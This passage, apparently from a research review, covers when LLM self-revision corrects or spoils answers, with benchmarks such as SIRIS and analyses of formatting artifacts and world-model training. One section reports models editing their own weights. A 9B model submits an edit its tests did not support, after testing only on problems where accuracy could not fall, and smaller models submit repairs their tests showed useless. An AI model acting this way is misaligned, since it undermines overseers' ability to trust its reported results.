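In Chen and Chen's household decisions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 67.7% of the time without notes, and the two larger models were right 85.3% of the time. The table shows the results for 1,000 drafts at each of these rates, assuming that revision spoils 5% of the right ones.

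| | p = 0.677 | p = 0.853 |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts | 677 | 853 |
| Wrong drafts | 323 | 147 |
| Right drafts spoiled at b = 5% | 34 | 43 |
| Correction rate needed to break even | 10.5% | 29.0% |
| Break-even ratio p / (1 − p) | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| Highest breakage rate that perfect correction could offset | 48% | 17% |

A better first draft makes revision harder to justify because there are more right actions to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct. At p = 0.95, there are 19 right actions for every wrong one. The mistakes a strong model still makes are probably also harder to correct, so c may fall as p rises.

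*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives this condition, which Liu and Meng found independently, and uses it to reexamine older results. In the test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one review. Only 9 answers were wrong at first, so the review corrected at most 9 and spoiled between 8 and 17. In Chen and Chen's results, true next states raised Llama's accuracy by 11.0 points and Qwen's by 8.4. By the same reasoning, they must have corrected at least 34% of Llama's wrong choices and at least 57% of Qwen's.

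Two of Zhang's results show how the net effect of revision depends on p, the model's initial accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B on math problems and Llama-3.1-70B on yes-no reading questions both corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 8B model spoiled 19.1% of its right answers, yet its accuracy rose 25.5 points, though some of its corrections may only have repaired the format of an answer. The 70B model spoiled only 5.4%, but its accuracy fell 1.1 points. Because 89% of its initial answers were right, its correction rate had to be 8.4 times its spoiling rate to break even, and it was only 6.4 times as high.

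The two rates describe the whole procedure, not the model alone. Reitich had two small models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, solve 500 arithmetic problems alone, and then again after reading each other's worked solutions. Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% after it read Mistral's solutions, as it corrected 32 answers and spoiled 114. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% after it read Llama's, as it corrected 263 and spoiled 10. Extra text in the prompt can also raise the breakage rate. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28, but it broke 100 when the prompt also contained material written by Mistral.

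### Deciding whether a simulator's error matters

A flawed simulator can still recommend the right action. *SIRIS* tests whether models can tell when it does, using decisions about how to run a language model for many users at once, such as which of four copies of the model should handle each request. The tested model receives four designs, a description of the expected requests, and the code and results of a simulator in which the researchers have planted one error. It must then pick the design with the best response time, as determined by the simulator without the error.

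The two problems in each pair have the same designs, planted error and recommendation from the flawed simulator, but different requests. The recommendation is right despite the error for one set of requests (the "upheld" problem) and wrong for the other (the "overturned" problem).

One error, for example, makes the simulator underestimate how much earlier work a copy can reuse, which puts designs that rely on reuse at a disadvantage. The flawed simulator recommends a design that only balances the load. Without the error, this design is still the best by 75% for one set of requests. For the other set, a design that relies on reuse is the best, and the recommended design's response time is about 28% longer.

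If U is a model's accuracy on upheld problems and O its accuracy on overturned ones, the two measures are

judgment J = (U + O) / 2  and  disposition D = (U − O) / 2

A model that always follows the simulator gets J = 50 and D = +50. A high J with D near zero means the model can tell the two situations apart.

After the model makes its choice, it gets a second prompt to review that choice and name any simulator limitation that matters. The prompt adds no evidence, but the model may open files it skipped before. Each of the thirteen models attempted each of 58 problems three times, for 174 choices per model. The table gives the number of right choices before and after the review, and the values of J and D after the review.

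| Model | Right before | Corrected | Spoiled | Right after | J | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 14 | 1 | 166 | 95 | −3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 137 | 14 | 1 | 150 | 86 | −7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 102 | 23 | 9 | 116 | 67 | +10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95 | 21 | 2 | 114 | 66 | +29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 31 | 10 | 110 | 63 | +24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94 | 20 | 4 | 110 | 63 | +18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 102 | 10 | 3 | 109 | 63 | +33 |
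| GPT-6 Luna | 99 | 8 | 3 | 104 | 60 | +37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87 | 16 | 1 | 102 | 59 | +40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 17 | 15 | 91 | 52 | +30 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87 | 2 | 0 | 89 | 51 | +49 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 86 | 3 | 0 | 89 | 51 | +45 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87 | 0 | 1 | 86 | 49 | +49 |

Twelve of the thirteen models improved, and in total the reviews corrected 179 choices and spoiled 50. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra each started with 89 right choices, so to improve, each had to correct a share of its wrong choices more than 1.05 times the share of right choices it spoiled. Sol corrected 36% of its wrong choices and spoiled 11% of its right ones, a ratio of 3.2. Terra corrected 20% and spoiled 17%, a ratio of 1.2, and ended with two more right choices than it started with.

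These gains depend on the test's even split between right and wrong recommendations. Sol corrected choices only on overturned problems and spoiled them only on upheld ones. If a share q of the simulator's recommendations is wrong, Sol's review helps only if 31q > 10(1 − q), which means q must exceed 24%. For Terra, the threshold is 47%. A simulator that people use in practice may well be wrong less often than that, and the same review would then spoil more choices than it corrects.

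Revision can still help a model that is usually right, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. The model's first choices were right 88% of the time, so to gain from revision it had to correct wrong choices at more than 7.3 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. It corrected 14 of its 21 wrong choices and spoiled 1 of 153 right ones, a ratio of 102. All 14 corrections restored valid recommendations that it had rejected in its first answer.

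The review also gave the models more time and a reason to open more files, so the results do not isolate the effect of reconsidering. GPT-5.6 Sol had read the faulty part of the simulator's code in 4% of conversations before its first choice and in 80% by the end. Many of its corrections may have come from that reading.

### Weak and strong first attempts

The formula leaves out how much better or worse one outcome is than another. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (Tian, Tang and Wu, 2026) measures revision on a task with graded results. A model sees a target picture and writes a program in TikZ, a drawing language, to reproduce it. After the program runs, the model sees the target, its own drawing and its code, and writes a revised program. Each drawing gets a score from 0 to 1 for its visual similarity to the target.

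The table covers 141 test pictures for which both programs produced a drawing, grouped by the score of the first attempt. The 8-billion-parameter model had been trained to revise in this way.

| First score | Pictures | Revision scored higher | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 17 | 76% | +0.026 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 29 | 55% | +0.003 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 39 | 54% | +0.002 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 26 | 54% | −0.003 |
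| 0.7 and above | 30 | 23% | −0.024 |

Revision clearly helped the weakest drawings. In the strongest group, only 23% improved and a third hardly changed. That group's average fell, although the 95% interval for the change (−0.059 to +0.003) just includes zero.

Part of this pattern would appear even if the model ignored its first attempt. The model samples its programs with some randomness, so a very high first score is partly luck and a second attempt will tend to score lower, just as it will tend to score higher after an unlucky first one. The table therefore overstates how well the model repairs weak drawings, though revising strong ones is still as risky as it appears.

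Revision did slightly better than break even when programs were judged only by whether they ran. On the final test of 945 pictures, 876 first programs produced a drawing and 69 failed. Revision repaired 14 of the failures (20.3%) and broke 13 of the working programs (1.5%), so the second call gained one working program overall. The correction rate was 13.7 times the breakage rate. Breaking even required a ratio of 12.7, because there were 12.7 times as many working programs as failures.

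### Keeping the draft unless the outcome shows a fault

The break-even condition also applies to a single draft. If f is the probability that this draft is wrong, revising it helps on average only if

f > b / (b + c)

*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives this rule for agents that a second model can interrupt. With GPT-5.6 Terra's rates in *SIRIS*, the threshold for f is 46%. If an exact simulator returns "Nothing happens.", f rises almost to 1, so the agent should revise. A forecast that the agent will arrive at a shelf with a vase on it hardly changes f, so a model that is usually right should keep its draft.

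Models often find faults in correct answers. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, five models that answer without long reasoning changed 342 answers from right to wrong on review and corrected 233. Criticism of a correct answer was the main cause for 69.6% of the spoiled answers. The loss was larger on easy questions (2.6%) than on hard ones (1.1%), as the formula suggests.

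Access to the original evidence reduces this damage. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) compares models that correct speech transcripts with and without hearing the recording. In three collections of recordings, models working from text alone broke 31.9%, 16.3% and 12.8% of the transcripts that had no errors. With the audio, they broke 2.6%, 1.0% and 2.3%. One text-only correction changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". The exact rates are uncertain because few transcripts were error-free before correction. When the models corrected their own transcripts, they also repaired slightly fewer errors with the audio, because they changed less overall.

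Telling a model to be cautious cannot replace such evidence. Zhang tried five review prompts on yes-no questions with eleven models, and all five lowered average accuracy. Accuracy fell least with a neutral prompt that told the model to change its answer only if the text clearly contradicted it. Prompts that pushed harder for a change added more spoiled answers than corrections. A strict rule can also prevent every correction. On math problems, OLMo-3-7B had to keep its answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction, and the same 533 of its 1,319 answers were right before and after the review.

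The fault also has to be one that changes the decision. In *SIRIS*, about a quarter of the responses that correctly identified the planted error still chose the wrong design. GPT-5.6 Terra found the reuse error in two attempts at the same upheld problem. It kept the right design in one attempt after weighing the lost reuse against the advantage in load, but switched in the other without estimating the size of the effect. On a different upheld problem, GPT-6.1 Sol calculated that the error had lowered the recommended design's predicted delay from about 3.03 seconds to 2.83. The next best design took 3.47 seconds, so Sol kept the recommendation.

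A small additional test in *SIRIS* supports asking for this comparison explicitly. The test used one sentence to instruct the model to check whether the error affected all designs equally and whether there was evidence against the leading one, and not to drop or keep the recommendation merely because a limitation existed. With this sentence, models solved 119 of 120 upheld problems and 75 of 120 overturned ones, compared with 108 and 71 under the ordinary review. The two groups of conversations ran separately, so some of the difference may come from their first answers.

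A program can check whether an action is executable. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) describes an agent in which a program compares each proposed action with the list of currently valid ones, fixes small mismatches and drops actions that are still invalid. The program also checks replacement actions, so a revision can't swap a valid action for an impossible one. WorldEvolver similarly filters forecasts by confidence, and the agent keeps its draft when the filter blocks a forecast.

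### Choosing between the draft and the revision

If the agent can evaluate both versions, it doesn't have to decide in advance whether the revision will be better. Tian and colleagues use a simple rule:

- If only one of the two programs produces a drawing, keep that one.
- If both do, keep the one with the higher similarity score.
- If the scores are equal, keep the first.

On the 945 pictures, 94.2% of the programs chosen by this rule worked, compared with 92.7% of first attempts and 92.8% of revisions. Their average similarity score was 0.565, compared with 0.538 and 0.545. Neither figure could have fallen, because the rule keeps the better of the two attempts by these same measures. Three other similarity measures that the rule does not use also improved, which is stronger evidence that it helps. Some of the gain may come from having two attempts, so two independent drafts might have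 done nearly as well.

The rule works here because the target picture is part of the task, so the program can score both drawings exactly as the final test does. A household agent would have to simulate both the draft and its replacement and judge which outcome is closer to the goal. WAC does this on websites by scoring new proposals and keeping the best earlier ones as candidates. If the scores contain errors, choosing the higher one again favours overrated actions, though the effect is small with only two versions.

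When a language model chooses between options, their order affects its choice. Reitich had a model pick one of four answers to each of 200 math problems. The model picked the original answer 79% of the time when it was listed first and 28% of the time when the order was shuffled. Shuffling raised both the correction rate (from about 26% to 35%) and the breakage rate (from about 2% to 8%). Overall accuracy fell from 79.5% to 77.0%, a difference of only five problems. Listing the original answer first therefore biases the model toward keeping it, which helps when that answer is usually right.

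Deciding from the draft alone whether to request a revision takes less compute. Zhang trained small classifiers to do this, using signals such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on yes-no questions, accuracy was 80.8% with no revisions, 72.3% when every answer was revised, and 86.0% with the classifier. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal questions, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the classifier gave no improvement. Zhang could not confirm for every classifier that the training and test questions were separate, so the reported gains may be too high.

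Designers can also measure c and b on sample tasks and omit the revision step wherever the formula predicts a loss. Reitich tested this on the arithmetic problems that Llama solved with Mistral's help. Rates from two sets of problems predicted a loss at all five difficulty levels in a third set. Accuracy on that set was 84.9% without the revision step and 64.9% when the model always used it.

### Limiting the rounds

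Applying the formula repeatedly shows what further rounds can add. If c and b stay the same, accuracy moves toward a limit at which corrections and spoiled answers balance:

p* = c / (c + b)

If each round of revision corrects 30% of wrong actions (c) and spoils 5% of right ones (b), accuracy approaches a limit of 85.7%. A model that starts at 67.7% gains 6.3 points in the first round, 4.1 in the second and 2.7 in the third, and each round uses the same number of calls. A model that starts at 85.3% gains almost nothing, and one that starts above the limit gets worse. Real gains probably shrink faster, because the model corrects its easiest mistakes first and c then falls.

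*BiVerify* (2026) presents a method that checks mathematical answers in several passes. It corrected 288 wrong answers at some point, of which 261 were still right at the end and 27 (about 9%) had become wrong again. Later passes also corrected 16 answers that an earlier pass had changed from right to wrong. This suggests that, at least for this method, the main reason to stop early is to save computation. The case for stopping early is stronger when the model lacks good evidence to guide its revisions. For example, GPT-4 lost further accuracy in its second review, and GPT-5 and GPT-4-Turbo did worse in WebShop with up to 50 checks than with two.

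A fixed limit applies equally to easy and hard steps. In *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents*, the critic instead runs only when the agent seems stuck, for example because the agent keeps reading the same observation or repeating an action that has no effect. The critic returns a short list of actions, and the agent then goes back to choosing its own actions.

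## How results change with model size

A larger model might self-correct better because it predicts outcomes more accurately, interprets them better, replaces bad actions more successfully, or spoils fewer actions that were already right. A model that is better at one of these is not always better at the others. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, while Claude detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%.

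Researchers usually give size as the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, so an 8B model has 8 billion of them.

### Predicting outcomes

An agent has to know where it is to predict what "go to garbagecan 1" will do. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested this kind of state tracking with Qwen3 models of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B that managed files by issuing commands. At each size, one agent reasoned before each command and another wrote its commands directly.

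Reasoning lowered the violation rate, the measure of failure in this test, at every model size. The reduction was 26.4 percentage points at 0.6B, 15.7 at 1.7B, 20.3 at 4B, 20.5 at 8B and 11.5 at 14B. The 0.6B figure is very uncertain (interval 10.2 to 42.8) because that model made few attempts that counted. Agents without reasoning improved gradually with size, while those with reasoning improved sharply between 1.7B and 4B.

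Predicting the next observation takes more than keeping track of the state. In Chen and Chen's household test, the 8B model recognized far fewer impossible actions than the 27B and 31B models, but the three models came from different families, so size may not explain the whole difference. Training can narrow the gap between sizes. The larger version of Qwen-AgentWorld scored 7.0 points higher than the smaller one at predicting observations before training, but only 2.3 points higher after it.

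Even a very capable model may predict well in one environment and badly in another. In *Dyna-Mind*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could simulate and solve Sokoban puzzles, but its simulation accuracy and success rate both dropped sharply in ALFWorld.

### Reading true outcomes

The cleanest test of how model size affects the reading of outcomes would give several sizes of one model family the same draft actions and the true next state after each action. None of the three closest experiments fully does this.

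Yu and colleagues came closest to testing the revision loop. As part of their training method, a model drafts a short plan, the program executes it in the environment, and the model then revises its answer with the draft and the true next states in its prompt. All the models they tried improved. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 improved more than Qwen2.5-7B, but these models differ in much more than size.

Chen and Chen's results seem to point the other way, since true next states raised the 8B model's decision accuracy the most. But the 8B model also had more than twice as many mistakes to correct. A fairer measure divides the gain by the room for improvement:

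share of errors removed = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100 − accuracy before)

By this measure, providing true next states removed about a third of the 8B model's errors and more than half of the 27B and 31B models' errors. The stronger models therefore made better use of true outcomes in both experiments.

Qian and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Each preview used up a turn, and the smallest model rarely called the simulator, so we can learn little from their results about how well each size interpreted the simulated outcomes.

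### Acting on test results

Testing a proposed change also shows a model a true outcome. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5 models of 2B, 4B, 9B and 27B try to improve themselves by editing their own parameters. Each model received its graded answers to practice math problems and a Python session in which it could read and overwrite its parameters. The models were not allowed to use ordinary training.

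The model could run itself up to 20 times. In a paired test, the edited and unedited versions answered the same problems with the same random seeds, and the model received counts of the wrong answers the edit had corrected and the correct answers it had made wrong. It could then submit or withdraw the edit.

| Model | Paired tests | What it did | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0 | Made no edit; only 10% of its code runs worked | Unchanged |
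| 4B | 17 | Kept adding edits that failed, then withdrew them all | Unchanged |
| 9B | 18 | Submitted an edit that its tests did not support | 47.5% → 0.0% |
| 27B, first session | 5 | Withdrew an edit that failed | Unchanged |
| 27B, second session | 15 | Kept an edit that its tests favoured | 57.2% → 58.3% |

The 4B and 9B models added random noise to parts of their parameters. They had at least as many test results as the 27B model, but when a test showed harm, they guessed at another change. The 27B model compared its internal states on finished answers with its states on answers that ran out of tokens, and edited along the difference. When tests showed that editing a late layer did harm, it moved to an earlier one. In eight later sessions with an extra check on reserved problems, it withdrew five times and submitted three edits, the best of which raised accuracy by 6.6 points.

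The 9B model's first mistake was to test its edits only on problems that the unedited model got wrong. Accuracy on such problems cannot fall, so these tests could not show that the edit would destroy the model's ability to solve the problems it had been getting right.

In another task, each model had to repair a copy of itself in which noise had replaced some parameters. The 4B and 9B models submitted repairs even though the repaired copies had solved no problems in the models' own tests. The 27B model found the damaged part and raised the copy's accuracy from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. A useless repair could not lower the copy's accuracy, which was already 0%, so the self-improvement task is a better test of whether a model acts on poor results.

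The evidence for a size threshold is weak. Each smaller model had only one session per task, while the 27B model succeeded in a second session. That session allowed 4,096 tokens per answer instead of 16,384, which made tests faster and left time for more of them. With the 16,384-token limit that all four sizes shared, the 27B model did not improve itself either. It only withdrew its failing edit sooner than the 4B model did.

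*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in a simulated household, gave the same four model sizes the task of improving themselves as household agents. The 2B model performed too poorly for its tests to measure anything. The 4B model tested its edits, found none that helped and withdrew, as its results supported. The 9B model never got a test result because it wrote its test request into a variable in its code and then waited for a reply. Its edit failed the final check. The 27B model ran 13 paired tests and kept an edit that raised task completion from 41.6% to 45.2%.

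A 4B model can respond to bad test results by giving up. In both studies, only the 27B model used such results to find a better action.

### Changing a wrong answer

A model may have trouble improving on its draft even with definite information that the draft is wrong. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, tested this with the Qwen-1.5 series on questions about social stereotypes. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the model must choose who was uncomfortable using the phone. The options are the grandson, the grandfather and "unknown". The correct answer is "unknown" because the text gives no clue.

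Each model answered, received a verdict on whether its answer was biased, and answered again. The 1.8B-parameter model failed to correct itself even when its own verdicts were almost always accurate or when the verdicts came from the answer key. Wang and colleagues suggest that about 7B parameters are enough for self-correction.

They attribute the failure to a lack of depth and capacity. Their proof shows that a transformer, the design behind most language models, can rank N scored answers and improve on them with N − 1 layers of a certain kind. This shows what a transformer with suitable parameters could do, but not what trained models actually do. Comparing two answers also takes only one such layer, so the proof does not explain why a model would fail to revise a single draft. The size threshold has probably moved since early 2024, because small models have improved a great deal.

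A more recent comparison appears to favour small models. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, the small model was Qwen3-8B and the large one Gemini-3-Flash. Besides the answers with planted flaws, the models revised 1,000 answers from real conversations in which a user had complained. The table gives the percentage of flaws that each model fixed, with and without feedback, and the share of errors that feedback removed. (For Qwen3-8B on planted flaws, the paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9% instead of the figures in its tables, which appear here.)

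| Model | Flaws | Without feedback | With feedback | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Planted | 49.2 | 80.8 | +31.6 | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Planted | 48.5 | 54.7 | +6.2 | 12% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Planted | 86.3 | 95.6 | +9.3 | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real | 26 | 53 | +27 | 36% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Real | 70 | 89 | +19 | 63% |

Qwen3-8B gained more points than Gemini-3-Flash on both the planted-flaw and real-conversation sets because it had more to fix, but it still ended lower. As a share of the possible improvement, Gemini-3-Flash gained slightly more on planted flaws and much more on real ones. The real-conversation figures are rough because the judge model agreed only weakly with human raters on that set.

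The result for GPT-OSS-20B doesn't fit any simple rule about size. The model has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-8B and started at almost the same level, but gained only a fifth as much. Its test was smaller, with about 400 answers, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 25 points.

The feedback in the table often described how to fix the flaw. Feedback that only indicates that something is wrong, like the outcome "Nothing happens.", helped much less. When the user said only that the answer was wrong, Qwen3-8B gained 10.3 points and Gemini-3-Flash gained 3.4, which reduced each model's errors by only about a fifth to a quarter.

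Some obstacles to changing course seem to weaken as models get larger, but others do not. The tendency to copy failed calls was weaker in the largest SmolLM2 model than in the smallest. Gumaan names 8B as the next size to test, which would take only a few hundred model runs and no full tasks. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when the errors come from someone else. This blind spot averaged 64.5% and was similar across model families and sizes. Words such as "But" and "However" led the models to correct more of these errors, so they evidently had the knowledge to do so.

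### Repaired formatting that looks like correction

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) show in *The Calibration Floor* that a higher score after revision often doesn't mean better answers in small models, although all these comparisons assume it does. They tested Qwen3.5 at 0.8B, 2B, 4B and 9B, with reasoning mode off, and Gemma-4 12B. Each model answered a question and then reviewed its answer up to twice without new evidence.

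A program grades such tests by looking for the answer in a fixed place, for example after a special marker. If the model runs out of tokens before it writes the marker, the program counts the question as wrong. Reviewing gives the model a second chance to put the answer there. The score then rises even if the model's reasoning was right all along.

Chen and colleagues separate the two effects by splitting the change in accuracy into three parts:

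total change = content change + recovered answers − lost answers

The content change is the number of answers that went from wrong to right minus the number that went from right to wrong, counting only questions where the program could read both the first and final answers. Recovered answers went from unreadable to right, and lost answers went from right to unreadable. The change in accuracy is the content change plus the recovered answers minus the lost answers, divided by the number of questions.

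The total can be misleading, as the results for two of the models show. Both models answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| | Qwen3.5-9B, 400 questions | Qwen3.5-2B, 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Content change | +3 | −7 |
| Recovered answers | +55 | +32 |
| Lost answers | 0 | −1 |
| Total change | +58 (14.5 points) | +24 (8.0 points) |

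The 9B model gained 14.5 points, the most of any model up to 12B, but only three of its 58 extra right answers came from changing a readable answer. The 2B model's readable answers got worse, even though it also appears to correct itself.

The model may have corrected some of the 55 recovered answers while repairing their format, so the split alone does not prove that they were right from the start. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding "Therefore, my final answer is" to the unfinished first answers and letting the model continue for up to 32 tokens. The 9B model then answered 66% of the questions correctly, close to the 70% it reached by reviewing its work.

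A stricter check kept the model's written reasoning from before and after the review but forced it to end each time with one of the option letters, which made every answer readable. The 9B model's gain then shrank from 14.5 to 5.3 points. Formatting therefore explains most of the gain, and the remaining third or so could be a real improvement or an effect of asking for the answer again. Across the eight cases with the most unreadable answers, the same procedure closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content change.

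Prompt wording alone can reverse the result. Review appeared to lower the 2B model's MMLU score by 5.3 points when the prompts often made answers run out of tokens, but it appeared to raise the score by 8.0 points once the prompts were repaired. Chen and colleagues also tried a published review prompt that had helped GPT-3.5. It lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on math problems from 89.5% to 88.2%, although the content change was slightly positive. The prompt marks answers with double hash signs, which Qwen also uses for headings.

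The same pattern appeared in two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Review raised their scores by 8.0 to 27.5 points, and the content change was zero in all five tests. But the program could not read 22% to 49% of their first answers, so a large part of each test does not measure whether review improved the reasoning.

The same error can occur with agents. In the household study by Fan and colleagues, 1,366 of the 27B model's 4,418 practice steps ended without any action because its replies reached the token limit first. A revision loop calls the model a second time at every step. If the second reply contains a valid command and the first did not, success goes up even if the model learned nothing from the simulated outcome. Experiments on revision should therefore count drafts without a readable command separately.

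### Leaving right answers alone

In three tests of all four Qwen3.5 sizes, the 0.8B and 2B models changed the content, not just the formatting, of 4.5% to 19.9% of their readable answers. These changes did more harm than good in five of the six model-test combinations. The 4B and 9B models changed at most 3.1%. Review spoiled a median of 5.5% of readable answers for the two smaller models and 0.1% for the two larger ones.

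The difference is large, but it is based on only four models. There are only three ways to split four models into two pairs, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance a third of the time. Chen and colleagues warn against reading the difference as a general rule about model size.

The larger models make few correct answers wrong partly because they change few answers overall. Gemma-4-12B changed no readable answers on three tests. Reviews did bring a small real gain on TriviaQA, a test with short factual answers, where the content change was +3.0 points for the 4B model and +0.7 for the 9B model.

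One possible remedy is to revise only the answers in which the model has little confidence. This works only if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well enough, measured as the chance that a model is less confident in a randomly chosen wrong answer than in a randomly chosen right one. The "calibration floor" in the paper's title is the lowest value of this measure at which selective revision gains at least one point. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the 0.8B model scored 65% and needed 84%. None of the 0.8B or 2B results reached the floor.

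The larger models often had useful confidence scores but little to gain from them, because even a perfect choice of which answers to revise would have added at most 3.6 points over revising all or none of them. Only the 9B model on TriviaQA had both a good enough confidence score and some room to improve, and a rule fixed in advance improved its results by just half a point on new questions.

GPT-6 Astra did much better in *SIRIS*, correcting most of its wrong choices and changing almost none of its right ones. During the review in *SIRIS*, models could open files they had not yet read, whereas the Qwen and Gemma models were given no new information. They may therefore have tended to keep their answers because they lacked new evidence, not because they were unable to revise them.

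### Comparing sizes fairly

Larger models usually write better first drafts, so they have fewer errors to correct, and those errors are probably harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the strongest model, from DeepSeek, was right 94% of the time and corrected 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for Claude. The DeepSeek model therefore made about six errors per hundred problems and corrected one of them. Its low correction rate could mean that strong models are poor at correcting themselves, or only that it had few easy errors left to correct. Giving every model the same wrong drafts would separate these explanations, although a model may treat another model's mistakes differently from its own.

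Comparing models from different families can also hide the effect of size, because families differ in their training data, how much they were trained with feedback, and whether they reason before answering. Even within a family, the effect depends on the task. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that small models often came close to large ones over repeated self-correction on TinyTruthfulQA, a short test of common misconceptions, but not on every task.

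The comparisons within the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families stop at 14B and 27B parameters, so they cannot show how the leading models of late 2026 handle a simulated outcome. *SIRIS* includes results for GPT-6 Astra, but they do not separate the effect of the model's size from that of its training.

### The evidence for each ability

| Ability | Sizes tested | Direction of the result | Strength of the evidence |
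|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting outcomes | Qwen3 from 0.6B to 14B; Llama 8B, Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B | Better in larger models; reasoning helps at every size, and training narrows the gap | Moderate for tracking the state, weak for predicting observations |
| Reading outcomes | Qwen2.5-7B against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1; the same 8B, 27B and 31B models; Qwen3.5 from 2B to 27B | Stronger models make better use of outcomes and test results | Weak, because the models come from different families or had one session each |
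| Changing course | Qwen-1.5 from 1.8B up; SmolLM2 from 135M to 1.7B; Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini-3-Flash | The smallest models often fail even when told they are wrong; no steady trend from 8B up | Moderate below 2B, weak above |
| Leaving right actions alone | Qwen3.5 from 0.8B to 9B; Gemma-4-12B | From 4B up, models spoil far fewer right answers but change few answers at all | Moderate for test questions, untested for agents' actions |

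## Training models to use outcomes

Training can teach a model how its environment works, for example that going to where the agent already is does nothing. It can also teach the model to habitually write a different command after reading "Nothing happens." A prompt may not teach either of these, and a model can learn one without the other. When Chen and Chen added the missing rules about impossible actions to the prompt, Gemma-4-31B predicted failures much better but did not choose better actions.

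Most training studies report only the success rate after training. That rate rises whichever of the two the model has gained, and also if the model has only learned to write its commands in the right format.

### Learning from actions the expert did not take

In imitation training, a model sees states from an expert's runs and learns to produce the expert's action in each. It never sees what a different action would have done. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, fill this gap in four steps:

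1. Take each state s in the expert's runs, together with the expert's action a*.
2. Have the model propose several other actions in that state.
3. Execute each one in the environment and record the next state s′. No reward is necessary.
4. Train the model on the results, either to predict them or to explain why the expert's action was better.

The prediction version, implicit world modeling, minimizes

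−Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

and then continues with ordinary imitation. In the explanation version, self-reflection, the model reads the next state after the expert's action and the next state after the alternative, and writes an explanation c of why the expert's action was better. Training then minimizes

−Σ log p(c, a* | s)

In the CD example, the expert takes the CD and the alternative is "go to garbagecan 1". World modeling would teach the model to predict "Nothing happens." after the useless move. Self-reflection would teach it to write something like "I am already at the bin, so going there would waste a step" and then take the CD.

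World modeling is meant to teach the model about its environment. Self-reflection comes closer to teaching it to revise a planned action, but doesn't train this directly. The model writes the explanation after seeing both outcomes, but is then trained to reproduce it from the current state alone. It also never receives a planned action that it could keep or replace.

The table gives success rates in ALFWorld, in percent.

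| Model | Prompt only | Imitation | World modeling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6 | 78.1 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8 | 78.1 | 82.8 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement. The percentages are consistent with a test of 128 games, in which the two new methods solved 5 to 10 more games than imitation did. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but both methods beat imitation with the same number of training steps for all three models in all eight environments that Zhang and colleagues tried. On a separate set of ALFWorld games that differed more from the training games, the gains ranged from 3.1 to 14.8 points.

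Two comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the recorded outcomes matter. When the model learned from explanations written without access to any alternative actions or their outcomes, its success rate fell to 74.2%, below plain imitation. When it learned only to prefer the expert's action to the alternatives, it reached 82.8% before training became unstable. But the first comparison removed the alternative actions as well as their outcomes, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing outcomes alone. A cleaner test would keep each alternative and pair it with the outcome of a different action.

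### Training with imagined outcomes in the prompt

Agents trained on early experience act without a forecast. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead puts forecasts in the prompt and compares a prompted agent with a trained one. Both agents use a separate world model trained on runs from the environment, so both can draw on the same knowledge of the environment's dynamics.

The prompted agent decides how many steps to look ahead, imagines that many steps with the world model, reflects on the result and then chooses its action. The trained agent first imitates expert runs. It then learns to produce the expert's action with an imagined future in its prompt, and to predict how far to look ahead. Finally, it practises in the environment with the reward

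reward = task reward − λ₁ × (imagined steps) − λ₂

where λ₁ is the price of each imagined step and λ₂ the price of each real one.

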